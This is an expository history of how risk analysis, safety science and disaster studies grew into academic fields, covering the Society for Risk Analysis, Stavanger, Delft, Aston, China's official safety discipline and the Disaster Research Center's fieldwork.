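From the beginning, some members of the Society wanted to train students in risk analysis. The Society's education committee lasted only from 1981 to 1984, but the Society ran short courses in Washington for many years. University centers let students do risk research as part of a degree in another subject. In 1989 the oil company Chevron announced a two-year fellowship in risk analysis, open only to people with a doctorate in science, mathematics or engineering.

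At its 1991 conference the Society held a panel on whether universities should offer a PhD in risk analysis. Tony Cox, who ran a consulting firm in Denver, was in favor. He said that risk analysis was already a field and had developed largely outside universities. Lester Lave of Carnegie Mellon University and others disagreed, saying that universities award PhDs mainly to fill academic posts in the basic sciences. Other professors on the panel thought risk analysts should first be well grounded in a recognized discipline, but should still be able to earn a doctorate in risk. John Graham, who chaired the panel and had founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, doubted that universities were organized to support the kind of interaction that departments of risk analysis would need.

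Lave's side had a point about the job market, but the argument is circular. Universities had few posts in risk analysis, so there was little reason to train people for them, and without trained people they could not staff a department. Other fields have overcome this problem, as communications did by starting with undergraduates. One audience member in 1991 expected risk analysis to overcome it too within 10 or 20 years, because people had once had the same arguments about systems engineering (the design of large technical systems as a whole), which universities had since accepted.

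In 1998 the Society tried to speed things up. Graham had proposed that it promote university centers for teaching and research on risk, and an education committee wrote a report on why the country needed them. The committee wanted the government to fund the centers through open competitions judged by other researchers, as National Science Foundation grants are. It recommended training for doctoral students, graduate students in fields such as medicine and law, and mid-career professionals. For undergraduates it asked only for good teaching materials. That was perhaps a mistake, since many departments need undergraduates to stay open.

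Yacov Haimes, then the Society's president, sent the proposal to the White House, every member of the Cabinet, congressional leaders and the agencies that used risk analysis. The Society mailed more than 200 letters and received about two dozen friendly replies, none of which committed any money. The education committee turned instead to a newsletter column that listed existing courses, which students had trouble finding.

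Two of the Society's leaders soon complained about the field's standing. Gail Charnley, its president in 1998 and 1999, called risk analysis a discipline but feared that its critics were winning. Many critics preferred the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. Charnley thought this approach would leave little use for risk assessment. John Ahearne, who became president at the end of 2000, said outsiders did not really recognize risk analysis as a discipline and promised to try to change that.

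### Aven's case for a separate science

Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has been the most persistent campaigner since then. In *An Emerging New Risk Analysis Science*, Aven (2017) writes that risk analysis is "not broadly accepted as a science in itself" and argues that it should be. His argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of work. Applied risk analysis produces knowledge about a particular activity, such as the side effects of a drug or the chance that a bridge will fail. Generic risk analysis produces knowledge about how to do such studies, such as how to express uncertainty when there is little data.

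Applied risk analysis always belongs partly to other fields, because doctors know more about drugs and engineers know more about bridges. Aven claims that the generic work belongs to risk analysts. Similarly, statisticians help with medical trials but also research statistical methods, and few people think statistics should be broken up among the fields that use it.

Aven has led groups of Society members who tried to write down what the generic part contains. In *Risk Analysis Foundations*, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) argued that the field has the standard marks of a science, a claim that partly depends on how strictly one judges its methods. They said that theirs was not an official view and that the nine of them did not agree on everything. They listed seven definitions of risk, including "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" and deviation from a reference value, and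 said that all seven express basically the same idea. This was a more relaxed way of handling the problem that Gratt's committee had failed to solve, and it left the choice between definitions open.

A larger group, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2018), then set out in *Core Subjects of Risk Analysis* what a two-year master's program should cover. Their list had five parts: fundamentals, risk assessment, perception and communication, management and governance, and solving real problems. They circulated a draft to the Society's members before settling on the final list. They argued that people should have to know the core of risk analysis to call themselves risk analysts, just as statisticians must know the core of statistics.

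The comparison with statistics is helpful, but it makes risk analysis look more established than it is. Statisticians argue about what probability means, but their introductory courses are much the same everywhere. The syllabus for risk analysis includes probability, cost-benefit analysis, psychology and law, most of which other departments already teach. It acknowledges that risk analysts do not own all of this material and that the debate over how to think about risk is unresolved. A university could accept all of Aven's argument and still teach risk analysis in its existing schools of engineering and public health.

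In a companion document, *Risk Analysis: Fundamental Principles*, the same group (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) described the lack of agreement on the field's scientific basis as "chaotic". They said that research funders' lists of sciences leave out risk analysis, and that there are rather few master's programs and professorships in it worldwide. Three years earlier, Aven and most of the same colleagues had written that there were "quite a few professorships" in risk assessment, risk management and related areas. Both statements may well be true, because many professors study risk but few of them hold posts in risk analysis. Only those few can count on their university to replace them with another risk analyst.

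### Does anyone list it separately now?

Recognition has improved a little, but unevenly. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a program with risk in its name, *Decision, Risk and Management Sciences (DRMS)*, but the program is about how people and organizations make decisions, and "risk analysis, perception and communication" is only one of its five areas. Proposals must have solid foundations in the social and behavioral sciences, which suits a psychologist who studies why people fear flying much better than an engineer with a new way to estimate reactor failures. The program also gives grants for doctoral dissertations, so a student can get federal money for a thesis on risk, most likely while earning a degree in another field.

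Aven (2020) wrote in *Risk Science Contributions* that few people, "including scientists and managers", know what risk science is about. Antonsen, Aven and Haavik (2025) write in *Reflections on Research Risk Science and Risk Science* that the name "risk science" has only recently come into common use. They add that many scholars who work on practical safety problems have regarded the field as a narrow school of thought concerned mainly with risk assessments and numbers. Its members would say it also covers communication, management and policy, but a university is unlikely to give a department to a subject that scholars in neighboring fields see as a technique.

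Risk researchers are also still divided. Ylönen and Aven (2025), in *A framework for understanding and dealing with tensions in risk science*, discuss tensions between applied and generic work, and between people who study accidents and people who study deliberate attacks. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Risk Science Fundamentals I* (2024), a webinar on the field's history, gave special attention to the debates over whether risk science is a distinct field. Others no longer want it to be one. *What are risk sciences?*, an article from KeAi, which publishes the newer journal *Risk Sciences*, quotes a researcher named Feng, who calls the subject "not a single discipline, but an ecosystem of interconnected research".

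### How Stavanger did it

The University of Stavanger, where Aven works, is the clearest exception. It has 25 professors in risk and safety, about half of them full professors, and roughly 100 students a year finish its master's programs. Aven explained in a university podcast how this happened. The interviewer was a colleague and co-author, and Aven himself played a leading part, so others might give more of the credit to luck or national policy. But his account includes plenty of setbacks and a fair amount of political maneuvering.

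Stavanger's safety programs grew out of two accidents in the Norwegian North Sea, an oil well blowout in 1977 and the 1980 *Alexander Kielland* platform disaster, which killed 123 workers. Stavanger, then a small college in Norway's oil capital, started a one-year safety course in about 1982 with support from Phillips Petroleum. In 1987 people from Statoil, the state oil company, helped pay for a specialization in safety and risk within the petroleum engineering degree. About seven students graduated from it in 1989. Many academics at the college saw no need for these programs and thought structural and mechanical engineers could teach the material in their own. Aven doubts that the programs would have existed without the oil companies.

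The government was another obstacle. It wanted each college to specialize, and Stavanger's specialty was supposed to be oil and gas. So the college put safety and risk into a degree called "offshore technology", a name ministers could approve, and lobbied members of parliament until it got permission. The program opened in 1992. A second program, on protecting society from disasters and other crises, opened in 1999, after a period of extreme weather had worried civil protection officials.

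The hardest fight was over the right to award doctorates. Stavanger's staff were supervising doctoral students in subjects such as blowout risk, but institutions elsewhere, including universities in Denmark and Scotland, had to award the degrees. A minister refused to give Stavanger the right, arguing that other colleges would then want it too. A new government granted it in the late 1990s, and Stavanger became a full university at the end of 2004, with risk management and societal safety as one of the four research areas that supported its application. Aven considers the right to award PhDs essential because it produces future professors, and thinks a department should hire some of its own graduates, though not only those. He can answer Lave's side from experience, which nobody on the 1991 panel could do.

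Stavanger's history also makes it hard to blame the shortage of departments on the lack of a definition. The college was building its first programs while Gratt's committee was failing to define "risk". The local industry feared accidents and was willing to hire graduates, so the college could start with a handful of students and expand. The Society, by contrast, asked Washington to pay for a national set of centers before most universities had shown that students would come. According to Aven, Norwegian professors are also paid to spend about half their working time on research, so Stavanger's staff could work on general questions about risk without first finding a funder that recognized the subject.

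The master's degree has since become much less tied to oil. The University of Stavanger now teaches risk analysis "independent of sector or specific application", with one track for engineers and another on governance. The governance track accepts applicants from fields as varied as psychology, police work and hotel management. Graduates go into energy, finance, health and government, and some have the title "risk analyst", which Gough's colleagues were reluctant to use.

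Even at the University of Stavanger, risk analysis does not have its own department. Its professors belong to the Department of Safety, Economics and Planning. The university describes the doctorate as one in science and technology, with a subfield called Risk Management and Societal Safety that also covers industrial economics and city planning.

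## How did safety science gain chairs, departments and degrees?

Risk analysts organized because they had nowhere to publish. Safety science, by contrast, grew largely out of the needs of factory safety officers, most of whom had no recognized training for the job. It began as an occupation and reached universities later.

### From factory inspectors to safety officers

Hale, Bianchi and colleagues (2005) trace safety work as an occupation back to Britain's Factories Act of 1844, which required employers to take measures such as guarding their machines. An inspector could declare part of a machine dangerous, but could prosecute the employer only if that part then caused an accident. Companies began hiring their own safety officers during and after the First World War. These officers mostly enforced discipline, making sure that workers followed the rules, wore protective equipment and left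 the guards on the machines.

After the Second World War, safety officers in several countries formed associations. According to Hale and colleagues, such associations usually set entry requirements, then defined the training and career path, and then tried to get legal protection for the tasks they regarded as theirs. They also encouraged universities to develop the subject. In Britain, a section for industrial safety officers opened in 1945 within a larger accident prevention society. It later became a separate institution and had its own membership exams by 1960, according to *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health* (Walters, 2024). Membership grew from 58 in 1945 to more than 47,000 in 2020, by which time the body was called the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health. Fewer than 20 percent of the members of the American Society of Safety Engineers, founded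 in 1911, were qualified engineers, so most had an obvious reason to want a degree in safety.

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then made the job harder by giving employers broader duties. For over a century Parliament had added detailed safety rules one at a time, an approach that a committee under Lord Robens criticized in 1972. An employer can obey a rule about machine guards by buying them, but to meet a broad duty, someone has to work out what could go wrong in the employer's own factory and how to prevent it.

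In *The safety professional in the UK* (2019), a history of inspectors and company staff during these changes, Hale and Booth argue that the Act required companies to get expert help with their safety management systems. These are the routines for finding hazards, setting rules and checking that people follow them. The requirement gave safety staff a "legal hook on which to hang their advisory role", a phrase quoted in Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026). A 1989 European directive also required employers to use competent advice. France and Germany went further and set qualifications for some safety staff.

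The law alone wasn't enough to create a profession. Denmark has to follow the same directive, but *Professionals without a profession* describes its health and safety advisers as a less distinct group than those in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. Advisers in those three countries formed associations early, and universities there had offered degrees in safety science and ergonomics since the 1970s.

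### Aston and Delft

Safety science began at several European universities within a few years. In *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management*, Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues (2015) list initiatives at Wuppertal in Germany in 1974, Leuven in Belgium in 1975 and Aston University in Birmingham, England, in 1976. Aston must have started a little earlier, because Sinnott (1975) thanked a professor there and the members of its "Safety and Hygiene Group" in a thesis on accidents in engineering workshops.

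Andrew Hale, who became the best-known figure in the field's rise at universities, helped found Aston's Department of Safety and Hygiene. (Hygiene here means protecting workers from harmful exposures such as dust and solvents.) Hale had started out at the National Institute of Industrial Psychology, and psychologists and ergonomists did most of Aston's accident research. They studied what workers knew just before an accident, and whether the workers had received too much information or misread it. Hale's 1978 doctorate was on the work and training of factory inspectors, and while at Aston he also helped set up a company, Health and Safety Technology and Management. The department therefore stayed close to safety practice, which gave it research questions and people to advise. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) lists Aston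 among 18 centers in eight countries that were still active in the 1980s.

Delft, a technical university in the Netherlands, took up the subject through a 1978 symposium on university teaching and research in safety. A road safety institute and the government's labor directorate helped organize it. An earlier Dutch symposium, on preventing losses in the chemical industry, ended in 1974, the day before an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. It had admitted only experts from industry, government and universities. The 1978 meeting also heard from trade unions, action groups and "science shops", university offices that did research for workers and local residents. Its subjects included safety at home, in sport and on the roads.

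The symposium led to the Safety Science Group, which its founders date to 1978 and Swuste and colleagues to 1979. The founding documents were in Dutch, and the founders didn't publish an English translation until 2017, in *Safety science, a founding fathers’ retrospection* (Stoop, de Kroes and Hale). The documents presented interdisciplinarity, a problem-solving orientation and a systems approach as the basis of safety science in any industry.

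Suppose forklift trucks keep hitting people in a warehouse. An interdisciplinary group would include an engineer who understands the brakes and a psychologist who understands what a tired driver notices. A problem-solving orientation means the group tries to stop the collisions, even if it learns nothing new about brakes or attention. With a systems approach, the group also looks at how different causes combine. For example, managers may pay drivers by the load, which leads them to speed through aisles that an architect made too narrow.

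Though sensible, none of these ideas gave the group a subject that other departments didn't already study, so its members had to show that combining other people's knowledge was a specialty in itself. The systems approach also had critics from the start. In 1978 the Dutch organizational psychologist Geert Hofstede argued that managing a company is a social process, and that its goals are usually too vague and its results too hard to measure for that kind of analysis.

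Professorships came a few years later. In 1982 the psychologist Willem Wagenaar took a chair at Leiden and began studying human error. His inaugural lecture was about a ship full of gunpowder that blew up in Leiden in 1807, killing hundreds. He argued that the captain, who had lit a cooking fire on board, probably didn't deserve all the blame, because many other people's decisions had led to the disaster. Hale moved to Delft in 1984 as professor of safety science. According to Swuste and colleagues, both professors met serious resistance from academics in other faculties.

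Hale stayed at Delft until 2007. According to *Professor Andrew Hale*, a tribute page from History of Occupational Safety and Health, the Delft group developed the first university master's courses in safety in the Netherlands, and Hale received a Dutch knighthood in 2006, partly for making health and safety an academic discipline. The tribute gives Hale much of the credit, but the companies and agencies that needed trained staff probably deserve a good share too.

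### A separate discipline, or part of every engineering degree?

Ten years after Delft set up its safety chair, Hale and de Kroes (1997) asked in *System in safety* whether it had been a good idea. The university's technical faculties could each teach safety as part of their own subject, so the question was whether a separate discipline could add anything of value to their teaching and research. Hale and de Kroes pointed out that companies and governments had the same argument about separate safety departments.

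Chemical engineering offers the best case for teaching safety inside each faculty. By the late 1980s, chemical plants had become so complicated that nobody could analyze their dangers properly without training in chemistry or chemical engineering. Delft and the University of Amsterdam both made process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, a required course for chemical engineers. A required course reaches even students who would never choose a degree in safety. Some of them will later design plants, and the design stage is often the cheapest time to make a plant safer.

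The case for a separate discipline is that some safety problems occur in many industries. A refinery and a railway may both have accidents because one shift forgets to tell the next about a fault. Chemical engineers would study the refinery and transport engineers the railway, and neither would have much reason to compare them. Hale and de Kroes described such comparisons as one of the Delft group's main concerns. The group planned its research as a grid of themes against areas of application, such as transport and work. It studied safety in individual workplaces, in organizations, and in society as a whole, including government. A mechanical engineering department is unlikely to have anyone who spends a career on questions about government, such as how inspectors decide which factories to visit.

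A separate department can also give everyone else an excuse to ignore the subject. An international framework for safety jobs avoids the title "safety manager" so that ordinary managers won't think safety is somebody else's responsibility. Similarly, engineering professors might drop safety from their courses once another department taught it.

At Delft this doesn't seem to have happened, at least in chemical engineering. The university had a professor of process safety by 1987, as well as Hale's chair. Stoop and de Kroes, two of the group's three founders who wrote the retrospective, worked mainly on transport, and they describe transport researchers across the university using the founding ideas. So a university can have a separate safety group and still work on safety in its other departments. It is harder to tell whether the group made the engineering faculties take safety more seriously,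 since the disasters of the 1970s and 1980s had also given them good reasons to.

### The journal

The field's main journal began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and became *Safety Science* in 1991. The first name suggested injuries at work, while the second could also cover a railway crash or a badly run hospital. Goerlandt, Li and Reniers (2022), in *Collaboration networks evolution of Safety Science from 1976 to 2019*, counted its research and review articles:

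| Period | Articles per year | Share with more than one author |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1990 | about 21 | 44% |
| 1991–2007 | about 48 | 66% |
| 2008–2019 | about 240 | nearly 95% by the end |

The journal changed more through its growth after 2008 than through its new name. In its first 15 years, 344 people wrote for it; between 2008 and 2019, 6,595 did. Some contributors belong to large groups that often write together, which suggests a settled community. But Goerlandt and colleagues found many small, unconnected groups whose members had published little in the journal and may have had only a weak link to the field. The most influential work moved from technical aspects of safety at work toward psychology and organizations, and later toward theory and models as well.

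In safety science, unlike risk analysis, the journal and the first university groups appeared at almost the same time. The groups at Wuppertal and Leuven began before the journal existed, so it can't have prompted them. It was probably more useful afterward, when people in the new posts needed somewhere to publish.

### Certificates and what universities teach

Professional certification makes it easier for universities to attract students to safety degrees. A professional body lists what its members need to know, and a degree that covers the list can count toward the certificate. Students have a reason to want the certificate because it lets safety officers show an employer, or a court, that an outside body has checked their competence.

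An international framework adopted by the Australian safety institute in effect reserves the higher of its two levels for university graduates. "Practitioners" usually have vocational training and carry out a safety plan in familiar conditions, while "professionals" usually have a university education, design the plan and deal with unfamiliar risks. Australia also has a board that accredits safety degrees, and a published body of knowledge that sets a standard for teaching. Sidney Dekker wrote its chapter on what "safety" means, *Global Concept* (2019). He is a professor of safety who has also flown Boeing 737s for an airline, and his career illustrates how closely the university subject and the working world still overlap.

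Nearly every medium or large Australian organization has safety professionals, but few of the institute's members are certified, because neither the law nor most employers require it. A safety coordinator can rise to adviser, manager and then director without any particular degree. In *The emergence of the occupational health and safety profession in Australia*, Provan and Pryor (2019) call for regulation of both education and licensing.

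According to Walters, employers have also strongly shaped what universities teach, because companies need people with the skills to run their safety management systems. This helps graduates find work, but it also gives people outside the discipline considerable influence over what its students learn. The law often protects the professional judgment of doctors employed by companies, but Walters found little sign that general safety staff have similar protection.

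The same few academics often worked on several of these structures. Hale ran the Delft group, edited *Safety Science* for 20 years, and chaired both the Dutch committee that certified safety engineers and the certification committee of a European network of safety associations. Having one person who knows what the journal, the courses and the certificates all require is useful in a small field, but a few people's ideas can end up in all three.

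### China makes it official

In China, safety science grew out of labor protection and gained official recognition from the government. According to China University of Petroleum's *0837安全科学与工程一级学科简介* (2019), an introduction to the discipline for universities, the first master's programs in safety began in 1981, and students could earn bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees by 1986. In 1992, a national standard for classifying the sciences listed "safety science and technology" as a "first-level discipline," meaning a major subject.

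In 2011, the government made "safety science and engineering" a first-level discipline for graduate education, a decision that mattered more to universities. The discipline now has its own code, 0837, and its graduates receive engineering degrees. Universities can offer five branches (safety science, safety technology, safety systems engineering, safety and emergency management, and occupational safety and health) or teach the subject as a whole. It covers natural disasters and public health as well as industrial accidents, and is applied in fields from mining and aviation to food and tourism.

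In China, the professional qualification came after the degrees. The country created a job title for safety engineers in 1997 and a system of registered safety engineers in 2002, more than twenty years after the first master's students enrolled. British safety officers, by contrast, had their own association and exams before Aston had a department. A university can therefore start teaching safety before the occupation is established, but it needs somebody else to create demand for its graduates, as the state could in China.

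The discipline now has institutions like those of older subjects. Tsinghua University, one of China's most prestigious, has a School of Safety Science, which convenes a national group that evaluates the discipline. *Current status of safety engineering education in China* (2021) found that the universities teaching safety engineering are mostly in the east and central north, with others in parts of the west and south. This roughly matches where the country's people and wealth are.

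China did all this without settling what safety science studies. *Critical Examination of Safety Science* (2004) defined the field's object as accidents and near misses in every kind of human activity. But *What is the object of safety science?* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2019) identified ten main views, none of which met all four of the paper's criteria for a good answer. The Society for Risk Analysis had not settled its own definitions either. China's experience suggests that a government can create a discipline just by adding it to the official list.

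In Abbott's account, a shared job market keeps the American list of disciplines stable. A central ministry can also bypass that market by approving degrees in a new subject across the country, which gives universities a reason to hire people to teach them. Poland recently gave the field official status too. Krause (2025) describes safety engineering there as a new scientific discipline within engineering and technology, and expects this to create opportunities for teaching and research on workplace safety.

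### Still on the fringe

Delft's group has lasted more than forty years, including nearly two decades since its first professor's tenure ended. It is now the Section of Safety and Security Science, and also studies deliberate threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. It shares the Department of Values, Technology and Innovation with other subjects, much as risk analysis shares a department at Stavanger.

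The founders of safety science still felt they had to defend it. In 2014 a special issue of *Safety Science* questioned whether the field had sound scientific foundations. Stoop and colleagues wrote their retrospective in response to what they called an apparent "identity crisis" among researchers on occupational safety and in the social sciences. They wanted researchers from different disciplines to accept one another's approaches as valid and to treat safety science as the place where those approaches meet.

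Ten years after the special issue, the Delft section presented the history of the field to the public in a set of posters. TU Delft's *The history of Safety Science from 1800-present* (2024), which introduced the posters, said that safety and security sciences were "still on the fringe of formal scientific recognition" despite almost two centuries of work.

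## How did disaster studies grow from civil defense contracts into a field with degrees?

Disaster studies began with the military question of how civilians would behave if American cities were attacked. In the early 1950s, American planners thought a war with the Soviet Union could bring nuclear or biological attacks, and many feared panic and a breakdown of order. Nobody could test this directly, so the armed forces paid social scientists to study peacetime disasters such as tornadoes and explosions.

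The researchers had little earlier work to use. Samuel Prince, a priest who helped with relief after a munitions ship exploded in Halifax harbor in 1917, wrote a doctoral thesis on how the explosion changed the city. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin published a book on war, famine and pestilence in 1942. Nobody built on either work, according to *Disaster Research*, a history of the field in an encyclopedia.

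*Launching the DRC* (Drabek, 2019) describes three groups that started work after the Second World War. Researchers under a Johns Hopkins University subcontract studied how atomic weapons would affect troops, and their fieldwork stayed classified for years. A group at the University of Maryland looked for ways to prevent panic and emotional breakdown. The third group, at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organization at the University of Chicago, did the most to start the field.

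### The Chicago field team

In 1948 a layer of warm air trapped factory smoke over Donora, Pennsylvania, and the smog killed 20 people. The Army Chemical Command, which worked on poison gas, noticed that some people had symptoms even though the smog had never reached them, and asked NORC to investigate. NORC's leaders thought they would arrive too late to collect good data, so they offered to set up a team that could go quickly to future disasters. Atomic Skies' *Learning from the Storm* (2014), a blog history that draws on the researchers' own accounts, puts the Army's payment at $50,000.

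Charles Fritz, a graduate student who had worked on the official survey of Allied bombing, led the team. Its members practiced on small accidents around Chicago, such as collapsed porches. Almost everyone they asked agreed to an interview, although many people had told them that disaster victims would be too upset to talk or would resent scientists who asked questions instead of helping.

Their largest study followed the tornadoes that killed 46 people in White County, Arkansas, in March 1952. Twenty-six researchers arrived thirteen days later and worked twelve-hour days for two weeks. They interviewed 423 residents, for an average of an hour and a half each, about when they had noticed the tornado, what they had done and whether they had slept badly since. Back in Chicago, they coded the answers onto punch cards. They found that panic was rare, contrary to the Army's expectations.

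In 1952, two years before the Army's contract ended, the medical services of the Army, Navy and Air Force asked the National Academy of Sciences to continue the work. The Academy's National Research Council set up a Committee on Disaster Studies, and Fritz moved to Washington to help run it. The committee published a series of reports and supported research by scholars from several disciplines, including a study of a 1953 flood in the Netherlands. It also studied disasters other than storms and floods. During a polio outbreak in Massachusetts in 1955, its technical director and a colleague led a team that interviewed 326 mothers about the decision to delay the start of school, as Cécile Stephanie Stehrenberger recounts in *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*.

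Fritz left in 1959, and the group closed a few years later. It had produced a lot of research, but many of the scholars it paid worked mainly on other subjects, and as a committee in Washington it could not award doctorates.

### A center on a contract

In 1961 two sociologists at Ohio State University, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas, were planning a study of how organizations cope with disasters. They invited a colleague, Enrico Quarantelli, who had worked on the NORC team as a student, to join them. The three asked the National Science Foundation for $50,000 over eighteen months.

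The foundation turned the three sociologists down, but before they heard about the decision, an official from the Office of Civil Defense telephoned. They never learned how the proposal had reached that office. At a meeting in Washington, a civil defense official suggested that they set up a research center, with a first contract of five years and about $200,000 a year to start. The Air Force was more interested in laboratory simulations and offered to pay for those. The three quickly agreed, and the Disaster Research Center opened in the fall of 1963.

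The founders called it a center because an "institute" would have had to be a formal new unit of the university. Ohio State gave it no money, and it ran on grants and contracts for about two decades. Buchanan (2014), in *A Half-Century of Service and Scholarship*, quotes Quarantelli's description of it as "a phantom organization", answerable only to itself. This gave the founders a lot of freedom inside the university, but it also left the university with no particular reason to keep the center open.

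The new Disaster Research Center chose to study the police, fire departments, hospitals and civil defense offices that had to respond to disasters, whereas NORC had mostly interviewed victims. According to the center's history, these organizations largely determine how well a community copes in an emergency, yet researchers had paid them almost no attention.

### Getting there first

The center became known for quick-response fieldwork, in which researchers travel to a disaster within hours or days, while the emergency is still going on. In 1966, Quarantelli explained the routine to the staff of a University of Colorado project on unidentified flying objects, who also needed to reach witnesses quickly. The talk later appeared as *Problems of Field Research* (1998).

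During working hours, a secretary listened to the news every hour. If a report sounded serious, someone called a local radio station, whose staff usually knew more than they had broadcast, and then the news agencies. One of the directors picked a team, usually no more than three people. Staff kept a bag packed, and each team took tape recorders, civil defense identity papers and an official-looking card for the car's sun visor, which usually got them through roadblocks. After the Alaska earthquake of March 1964, the first two researchers were on a plane an hour and 45 minutes after hearing the news, and five were in Anchorage within a day.

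Quarantelli gave two reasons for hurrying to disasters. People who are busy running an emergency cannot describe all of it afterward, however honest they are, so someone else has to be there to observe. People are also much more open during an emergency. When Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans, Quarantelli walked into the mayor's office without having to get past a secretary.

Speed also helped the researchers get accurate accounts. The longer they waited, the more the people involved agreed on what should have happened and reported that the right officials had made the right decisions. The researchers therefore collected police and fire departments' recordings of their calls and checked later interviews against them.

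The first trip was only a reconnaissance. About one in three led to a full study, usually two or three weeks later so that exhausted staff could take time off first. These studies took a lot of the organizations' time. After a tornado in Topeka, Kansas, the center told a police department of about 120 people that it wanted to interview some 80 of them for at least two hours each, and the police agreed. The only flat refusal Quarantelli could remember came from a Florida electric company, which first agreed to a study and then said that Florida didn't have disasters, because they were bad for tourism.

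The laboratory work used material from the field. On October 31, 1963, propane gas exploded at a coliseum in Indianapolis, killing 81 people. Four of the center's staff left the next morning and worked out their interview questions on the way. Drabek, one of the center's first two full-time research associates, later used recordings of the police calls to design a simulation for police dispatchers from Columbus, Ohio. The dispatchers handled several sessions of ordinary calls and then, without warning, a simulated plane crash. Drabek was shocked to learn afterward that they had thought the results might affect their pay and promotion, although nobody had told them that. The Air Force lost interest in the simulations in the late 1960s, Haas left, and the center kept to fieldwork.

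### One center's students

The center's main advantage over the committee in Washington was its graduate students. It employed about ten at a time as research assistants, half-time during the school year. Quarantelli invited them to all staff meetings, because a student alone in a damaged city might have to decide on the spot whether a hospital was worth studying. The students worked alongside a few full-time research associates, some of whom had made as many as 20 field trips by 1966 and were far more experienced than the directors. In class, Quarantelli had students present their research mistakes to one another, and he offered one student a job after hearing the presentation.

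By 1989 the center had carried out more than 450 field studies, according to *The Disaster Research Center (DRC) Field Studies of Organized Behavior* (Quarantelli, 1997). *Disaster Research* credits the center with about three dozen doctoral dissertations in its first 36 years. Its graduates went on to use the method elsewhere. Drabek wrote a dissertation on the police simulation, became a professor in Denver and won a grant to study how families there had evacuated during a flood in 1965. He later helped another young sociologist, Dennis Mileti, with a dissertation on flash floods in South Dakota.

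Most of these students earned their doctorates in sociology, so they could apply for ordinary jobs in sociology departments, which helped them and spread the field at little expense. But because so many researchers trained at one center, the field also took on that center's habits. Stehrenberger notes that women were severely underrepresented in disaster research well into the 1990s, partly because people thought men could better stand the hardships of fieldwork. For a long time William Anderson, one of the center's first students, was the field's only leading Black scholar. Stehrenberger argues that this narrow membership helps explain why researchers were slow to study how gender and race affect what happens to people in disasters.

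The center nearly didn't outlast its founders. Dynes left in 1977 to run the American Sociological Association, Quarantelli was approaching retirement, and Ohio State had no successor ready to run it. The University of Delaware then recruited Dynes to lead its sociology department, and in 1985 he and Quarantelli moved the center and its library there. Buchanan calls this serendipity, and it also shows how much a center can depend on the support of a department head.

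The University of Delaware now offers master's and doctoral degrees in disaster science and management, taught in part by faculty from its Disaster Research Center. The center is no longer made up only of sociologists. Cox, Kendra and colleagues (2019) report in *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* that its faculty teach in public policy, engineering and epidemiology, and that it had nearly 40 affiliated graduate students and had made some 700 field deployments. Its two directors at the time held professorships in public policy and in sociology, so even the oldest center in the field relies on other disciplines for its posts.

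### Floods and geographers

A separate line of research began in geography. Gilbert White, a geographer trained at the University of Chicago, published *Human Adjustment to Floods* in 1945. American engineers mostly treated floods as a problem for dams and levees. White pointed out that people could also raise their buildings, buy insurance, improve warnings or build somewhere else, and asked why they so rarely considered these options. A levee may even increase the damage, because it keeps out small floods and so encourages people to build behind it. A rare flood that comes over the top then destroys far more houses.

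White returned to Chicago as a professor in the 1950s and, with students such as Robert Kates and Ian Burton, extended this approach to other natural hazards. The geographers studied decisions that people make years before a flood, while Quarantelli's teams mostly studied the first days after one. According to *Disaster Research*, the two groups began to come together in the late 1960s. White moved to the University of Colorado, where in 1976 he founded what is now the Natural Hazards Center, which puts researchers in touch with officials who might use their work. Texas A&M University later opened a third large center, with staff from several disciplines.

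### A committee and a journal

Disaster researchers had centers for about twenty years before they had an international body. According to the Disaster Research Center's *E.L. Quarantelli*, Quarantelli was the first president of the International Research Committee on Disasters, from 1982 to 1986. He also founded the *International Journal of Mass Emergencies and Disasters* and edited it from 1983 to 1987. *Disaster Research* instead dates the committee to 1986. Like Andrew Hale in safety science, Quarantelli helped build much of what his field needed.

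The committee belongs to the International Sociological Association. By the late 1990s it had members in more than thirty countries, and at the association's 1998 congress it organized fourteen sessions with more than 75 papers. The committee's journal is free online, which helps emergency officials who have no university library. The British journal *Disasters* had started earlier, in 1977. Later journals include *Natural Hazards*, founded in 1988, and the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction*, founded in 2012, both of which also publish work by engineers and natural scientists. The order of events was different in risk analysis, whose founders wanted a journal first. Disaster researchers could already publish in sociology journals and their own center's report series.

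### What is a disaster?

Within months of the center's opening, its staff began arguing about what counts as a disaster. Fritz had defined it as a disruptive event concentrated in time and space, which had seemed clear. Then a team came back from a major flood in Cincinnati, which flooded so regularly that officials had stayed ahead of the water and felt no particular stress. Some staff started to talk about a "routine disaster", which sounded like a contradiction.

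In 1966, Quarantelli argued that an event is a disaster only if it disrupts the life of a community. This excluded most plane crashes, although NORC had studied several. He also excluded most mining accidents, because he thought mining towns expect catastrophes and know what to do when they come. These included one six weeks earlier in the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses and killed 144 people, most of them children. The definition made sense for someone who studied confusion in organizations, but probably no one in Aberfan would have accepted it.

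Other definitions followed, and they classify some real events differently. Suppose all 20,000 residents of a town flee because of a false rumor that a dam has burst. The evacuation is a disaster if disasters are defined by social disruption, but not if they are defined by their physical cause, because there was no flood. By the late 1980s, some researchers saw disasters as signs of existing weaknesses in a society. On that view, a storm that floods a badly built slum only reveals a disaster that had been developing for years.

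Researchers also disagreed about whether to include riots, wars and terrorist attacks. Most wanted to leave them out because the harm is deliberate, although the center had studied civil unrest during the 1960s. Quarantelli argued in *Disasters and Catastrophes* that everyday emergencies, disasters and catastrophes differ in kind as well as size. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 became the standard example of a catastrophe. Cox and colleagues explain that it left many local officials unable to do their usual jobs and damaged the neighboring towns that would normally have sent help, so adding more ambulances to an ordinary disaster plan would not have been enough.

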